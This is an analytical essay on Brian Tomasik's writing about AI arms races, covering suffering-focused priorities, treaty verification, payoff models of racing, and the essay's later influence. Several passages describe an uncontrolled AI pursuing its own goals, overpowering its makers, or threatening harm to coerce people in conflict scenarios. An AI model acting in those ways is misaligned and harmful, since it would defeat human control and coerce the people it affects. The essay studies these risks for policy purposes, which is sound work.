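Partly successful safety work might be worse than either success or complete failure. Tomasik calls such outcomes near misses in a later essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI trying to fill space with happy creatures might slightly misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of mentally ill ones. This risk is close to zero without any safety research, because the AI's goals would be very different from human ones, and it is zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so more safety work could increase or reduce the risk, depending on how much has already been done. An arms race might leave the work half done, near the peak, but modest cooperation could also move a very careless project closer to it. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses would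 cause more suffering overall than other kinds of AGI.

The choice would be easier if the first AGIs were emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains. Even uncontrolled emulations would have broadly human goals and would usually want to colonise space, so losing control of them would be unlikely to reduce suffering. Tomasik thinks a race to build them would probably cause more suffering than a careful transition. But he sees only a 30% chance that emulations will arrive before human-level AI designed from scratch, the kind companies are now developing.

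### Why control alone is not enough

If human control is almost as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it, a suffering reducer has little reason to support cooperation just because it keeps humans in control. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make the moral blind spots in those values permanent. Cooperation also has to change how people use their control, which is the purpose of a bargain.

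Tomasik's scores suggest that a small change might be enough to make the human-inspired future better than rogue AI. A bargain could plausibly reduce suffering from subroutines, experiments and simulations people want for their own sake, which together account for 190 points in the human-inspired future. Cutting them by a tenth would bring its total to about −209, the same as rogue AI's, and any larger cut would give it the better score. The numbers are invented, but the argument still holds if they change somewhat, because people could agree to do these things differently.

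The bargain also requires humans to control the AI, because an AI that pursued its own goals would have no reason to honour a deal between its makers.

The link between peace among states and a bargain that includes suffering reducers is weaker. The United States and China could agree to share the benefits of AGI without either mentioning suffering subroutines. Tomasik would reply that open and democratic societies give more kinds of people a say than a dictatorship does, and that peace helps such societies last. That makes a better bargain more likely, but suffering reducers would still have to win a place in it. They have more to offer if they have votes, allies or useful expertise, which is partly why Tomasik urges them to stay on good terms with supporters of colonisation.

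### When cooperation backfires

*Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* gives an example of how progress that seems to help everyone can leave suffering reducers worse off. Many altruists support disaster shelters, which would help humanity recover from a near-extinction and eventually colonise space. Tomasik probably opposes them, because they make colonisation more likely without making people's values more humane. Suppose that 10 people work for shelters and 1 works against, and that the net effort going into shelters is the difference, 9. If better education multiplies both groups by 100, the net effort becomes 1,000 − 100 = 900. Suffering reducers make up the same fraction as before, but a hundred times as much net effort goes into something they oppose.

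More cooperation could have the same effect if it mainly helped the majority carry out its plans. A bargain might avoid this, but only if the majority wants something from the minority. For example, supporters of shelters could get them in return for backing rules against painful simulations.

In 2013 Tomasik tentatively argued that even negative utilitarians might want to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes, because the survivors would be more likely to fight wars and race for AGI. In a note dated 20 July 2015, he wrote that he had become less hopeful about this argument, because some catastrophes, such as an attack with engineered diseases, had a significant chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. Extinction would prevent humans from colonising space, so he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than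 AI. He made an exception for AI because he thought most AGIs would colonise space even after humans were gone. He had already written that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, even if the calculation seemed to favour them, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them.

This change weakens the case for work on peace less than the case for work on pandemics. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median estimates put the chance of killing more than a million people at 30% for both nuclear wars and the biggest engineered pandemic, but the chance of extinction at 1% for nuclear wars and 2% for the pandemic. A nuclear war is therefore more likely to leave hostile survivors, the outcome that first worried him. The difference is small, though, and the figures come from a survey of opinion.

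### A pause in AI development

The same uncertainty affects proposals to pause AI development. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (6 June 2024), the philosopher Magnus Vinding questions whether a pause would reduce suffering. He points out that supporters often assume human control is good and losing control is bad. He cites Tomasik's 52% figure against this assumption, and thinks it unclear which outcome carries a greater risk of astronomical suffering. A pause that gave safety research time to catch up might just replace one danger with another of similar size.

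Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, and he thinks a reasonable person could favour one. But he doubts that most realistic pauses would be clearly beneficial, and he expects other work to reduce suffering more. He prefers research on preventing the worst AI outcomes and efforts to make more people care about them.

Vinding's argument applies to cooperation that only provides more time. It is weaker against an agreement that also requires developers to avoid painful simulations, because that directly improves the human-controlled future. Still, Tomasik's priorities are close to Vinding's. In 2013 Tomasik called compromise one of the most important projects for suffering reducers. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he later gave cooperation on AI values a low score, partly because millions of altruists were already working on the politics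 it depends on. In the same list, he gave 10 out of 10 both to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering and to designing AI that would not spread suffering even if people lost control of it.

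## Can a race be avoided, and what did later work take from the essay?

Tomasik's argument is useful to donors only if people can help bring about cooperation. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, he lists ways to avoid a race, but he also quotes two authors who doubted that arms control could stop a technology governments wanted.

### Tomasik's remedies

Tomasik writes that verification has been a weak point of nuclear arms control, because a state that can't check on its rival well enough may hold back while the rival arms. His remedies therefore include better verification and better-designed nonproliferation treaties. He thinks robotic and nanotechnology weapons might be a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, since states can build them more secretly.

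Other remedies would strengthen enforcement. A stronger UN could punish a state that broke an agreement. A world government could prevent races altogether, because an authority with a monopoly on military development would have no rivals. Tomasik calls global unification perhaps the best hope, and speculates that people's loyalty to their countries could be redirected to the whole world. But in his list of beliefs he gives only a 25% chance that a full world government will develop before human-level AGI. He therefore also calls for arms control that works between separate states.

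The remaining remedies would change what states want. Trade and democracy have historically made war less likely, and weaker nationalism would reduce enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity makes the leading team more careful even without a treaty. These changes don't require inspectors, but they are slow, and advanced technology could undo some of them. Tomasik cites the writer Mike Treder, who argued that nanotechnology would let countries make their own goods and energy, leaving them less reason to keep the peace with trading partners. An AGI that could run a country's factories might have the same effect. Tomasik suspects that countries would still be desperate to trade knowledge about the technology, though he concedes that a clear leader might prefer to attack before its rivals caught up.

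### What arms control has stopped

The most discouraging evidence in the essay comes from Ted Greenwood's *Technological change and nuclear arms control* (1986). Greenwood found no case in which an agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. He thought the SALT II treaty might have restrained the Soviet Union in one area, the number of warheads on existing missiles. In a later article he called the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles arguably more significant, but it restricted one use of a known technology and did not limit development.

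The legal scholar John McGinnis was just as pessimistic about AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would face the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. Such weapons bring power and prestige, and he thought international institutions could not verify a ban on making them.

Against this, Tomasik points to successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. He thinks the chemical weapons ban matters because it sets a precedent that governments can extend to other weapons. He acknowledges that some people scoff at it, since conventional weapons can kill just as many people.

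These examples are compatible with Greenwood's finding, which covers only technology that the United States wanted. Biological weapons can infect the army that uses them, which some scholars think helps explain why armies have rarely used them despite a weak convention against them. Governments could also give up blinding lasers without giving up other lasers. Agreements seem to last when governments do not badly want what they are giving up. The prospects for an AGI agreement therefore depend on whether governments come to see a hastily built AGI as a danger to themselves.

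### A race that neither side should want

Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-informed government would see it that way. They accept the main assumption of people who favour racing, which is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They then argue that this assumption makes racing extremely dangerous for the country that does it:

- **War.** A rival with nuclear weapons might attack data centres and chip factories to stop the project. Better secrecy would not remove the danger. If the rival's spies can steal the research, it keeps pace, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.
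- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage makes that more likely.
- **Dictatorship at home.** The few people in charge of such an AI could overpower their own government. An American project meant to defend democracy against China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

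If each side understands these dangers, the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs (A's payoff is first).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both sides expect it, and so is a mutual race.

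Verification can achieve more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knows its rival is complying has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, that state still gains by cheating, so inspections work only if somebody punishes the cheaters they catch.

The inspections don't need to be perfect either. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. With these payoffs, holding back is better for A whenever p is more than one ninth, or about 11%.

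That low figure depends on the payoffs, and another example in the same paper implies a much higher one. In that example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will then race, because racing carries the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

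The second example leaves out the risks of war and dictatorship. If those risks raised the total danger of racing to 50%, the United States would need to be only 50% confident that other countries were complying. The more dangerous governments believe racing is, the less reliable verification has to be. Officials who expect their own project to go well will therefore demand near certainty that others are complying.

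### What an agreement would have to cover

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would fail. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that would also reveal its military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the conflict is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general.

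Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence is more feasible, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe with their own satellites and sensors. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 report on such mechanisms by MIRI, the institute whose research Tomasik ranked above work on cooperation.

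This partly answers McGinnis, because a project that needs a huge data centre is much easier to detect than a small team. In 2013, a secret project could seem nearly impossible to find. One early reader of Tomasik's essay posted a scenario in which an American president has little hope of infiltrating China's AI programme because it consists of twenty software engineers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or found algorithms that needed far less computing power.

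A more immediate difficulty is that their proposal assumes inspectors can distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. The companies with the most capable models also sell them, and the NSA has used one. The same training run could produce both a company's next product and a step toward superintelligence. An agreement would probably have to limit the size of training runs or the abilities of the resulting models, whatever their purpose, which would cost companies money. Governments would be giving up something they want, and Greenwood found that agreements fail in such cases.

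How to enforce a treaty is also hard to settle. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope the fear of war will be enough to deter cheating once leaders understand the danger. The world would then not need the powerful global authority Tomasik hoped for, but a mistaken report of cheating could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

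Others have proposed shared institutions. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, suggest that a UN agency build the world's first and only AGI, with countries contributing money and resources as they do for the International Space Station. They also propose a global task force to monitor AGI research, delay it and enforce safety guidelines. Like Tomasik, they doubt that a world government will arrive before AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions proposals for a worldwide moratorium, an international agency and an international monopoly on advanced AI research. The monopoly would be modeled on the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, which the Soviet Union did not accept.

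Smaller steps don't depend on these. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that countries might cooperate on safety research even if every other initiative failed, and that one country's research could make everyone's AI safer. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could keep an accident from turning into a conflict but would not limit what either country builds.

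### Whether to talk about a race

All these proposals require governments to take AGI seriously. But a friend who discussed the topic with Tomasik worried that if governments took the idea of an AI arms race more seriously, they might start one sooner, leaving less time for safety work.

Tomasik found support for this worry in a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers had discussed with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

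Tomasik also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If many people know a secret and each decides alone whether to publish it, the most optimistic of them may publish even when most of the others think it unwise. He wrote that if silence turned out to be best, people could still promote international cooperation for other reasons. One LessWrong reader asked whether he had really just published an idea when it was still unclear whether anyone should discuss it publicly. Another thought that if governments were overlooking AI, people should probably encourage them to keep doing so.

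Tomasik's gut feeling was that open discussion was not too risky. Powerful AI already appeared in popular films, so nobody could contain the basic idea. Governments could not design verification or restrictions for a technology they did not understand. If they started thinking decades ahead, they would have time to try negotiating before they lost much ground. He also expected a concrete account of an arms race to persuade more people than a vague wish for world harmony. He had heard only his friend criticise public talk about arms races, though he realised that people who thought it dangerous would tend to keep quiet.

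The West Point conversation supports Tomasik's decision to publish, because it shows that military officers could work out the logic of a race before he wrote about it. But the cadets and staff also knew about the dangers of advanced AI and still expected their government to go ahead, because they assumed that a rival would. Warnings about danger are therefore unlikely to produce restraint unless governments also believe that they can hold their rivals back. Presenting the danger together with possible remedies, as Tomasik's essay did, was probably the best approach.

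It is no longer possible to keep the idea from governments. Tomasik's list of beliefs includes a 67% chance that, at least ten years before anyone builds human-level AGI, debate about AGI risk will be as mainstream as global warming was in 2015. The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the 2025 AI Action Plan and Trump's accord with AI companies were all public. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) openly discusses how competition between the United States and China could affect nuclear stability. Developers can still keep their methods secret, and people who write about a race can choose whether to emphasise the prize or the danger.

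### The essay's influence

Later authors often agree with Tomasik, but that doesn't show they got their ideas from him. His former institute is a natural place to look for his influence. Four years after the essay, Sotala and Gloor of that institute wrote that reducing the risk of arms races, and helping different value systems shape the world as they wish, could also help prevent astronomical suffering. The essay had only touched on this link between arms races and suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Shulman, Armstrong and colleagues, and the economist James Miller on the danger of arms races, but they cite Tomasik only on wild-animal suffering and suffering subroutines.

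The Center on Long-Term Risk's later research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, does not list Tomasik in its references. Tomasik worried mainly about what countries would do while building AGI, whereas the agenda concentrates on conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. In the preface, the Center ranks conflict among the most important sources of astronomical suffering. For example, an AI might threaten to harm something altruists care about to make them give in.

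One example in the agenda resembles Tomasik's bargain between ecologists and welfarists. Two countries both want a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning a war over it. They could run a trusted simulation of the war and let its result decide who gets the territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each side, the odds are even, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. The expected value for each side is then 30 from a war and 50 from the simulation. The countries would still need a way to make sure the loser accepts the result.

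The agenda also gives a reason to be cautious about transparency. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing away the steering wheel, but only if the other driver sees this happen. Letting rivals observe each other's AI systems could therefore make promises easier to believe but also make threats more effective.

Outside the institute, the proposals closest to Tomasik's remedies seem to have been developed independently. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's UN agency resembles what he wanted, but none of their 26 references is to him. Katzke and Futerman don't mention him either. Later authors on AI races cite other works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Armstrong and colleagues' model, as does *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries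 to a moratorium on superintelligence, cites Katzke and Futerman.

Nothing in these papers suggests that *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* shaped the study of AI races, though it appears in an online bibliography kept by the researcher Pablo Stafforini and other works may cite it. Tomasik said that all of its material was already public somewhere, so authors who reached similar conclusions could easily have done so without him. For the same reason, the essay probably did little to start a race.

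Tomasik's influence is easier to trace in writing about whether AI systems can suffer. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) found that 8 of the works it examined, or 3%, mentioned him. It reports that he coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in a 2011 forum post, and that his writing directly inspired an advocacy group called People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners. (Reinforcement learners are AI systems trained by reward and punishment.) The group set up a website to argue that machine minds have moral weight in the same way humans and other animals do.
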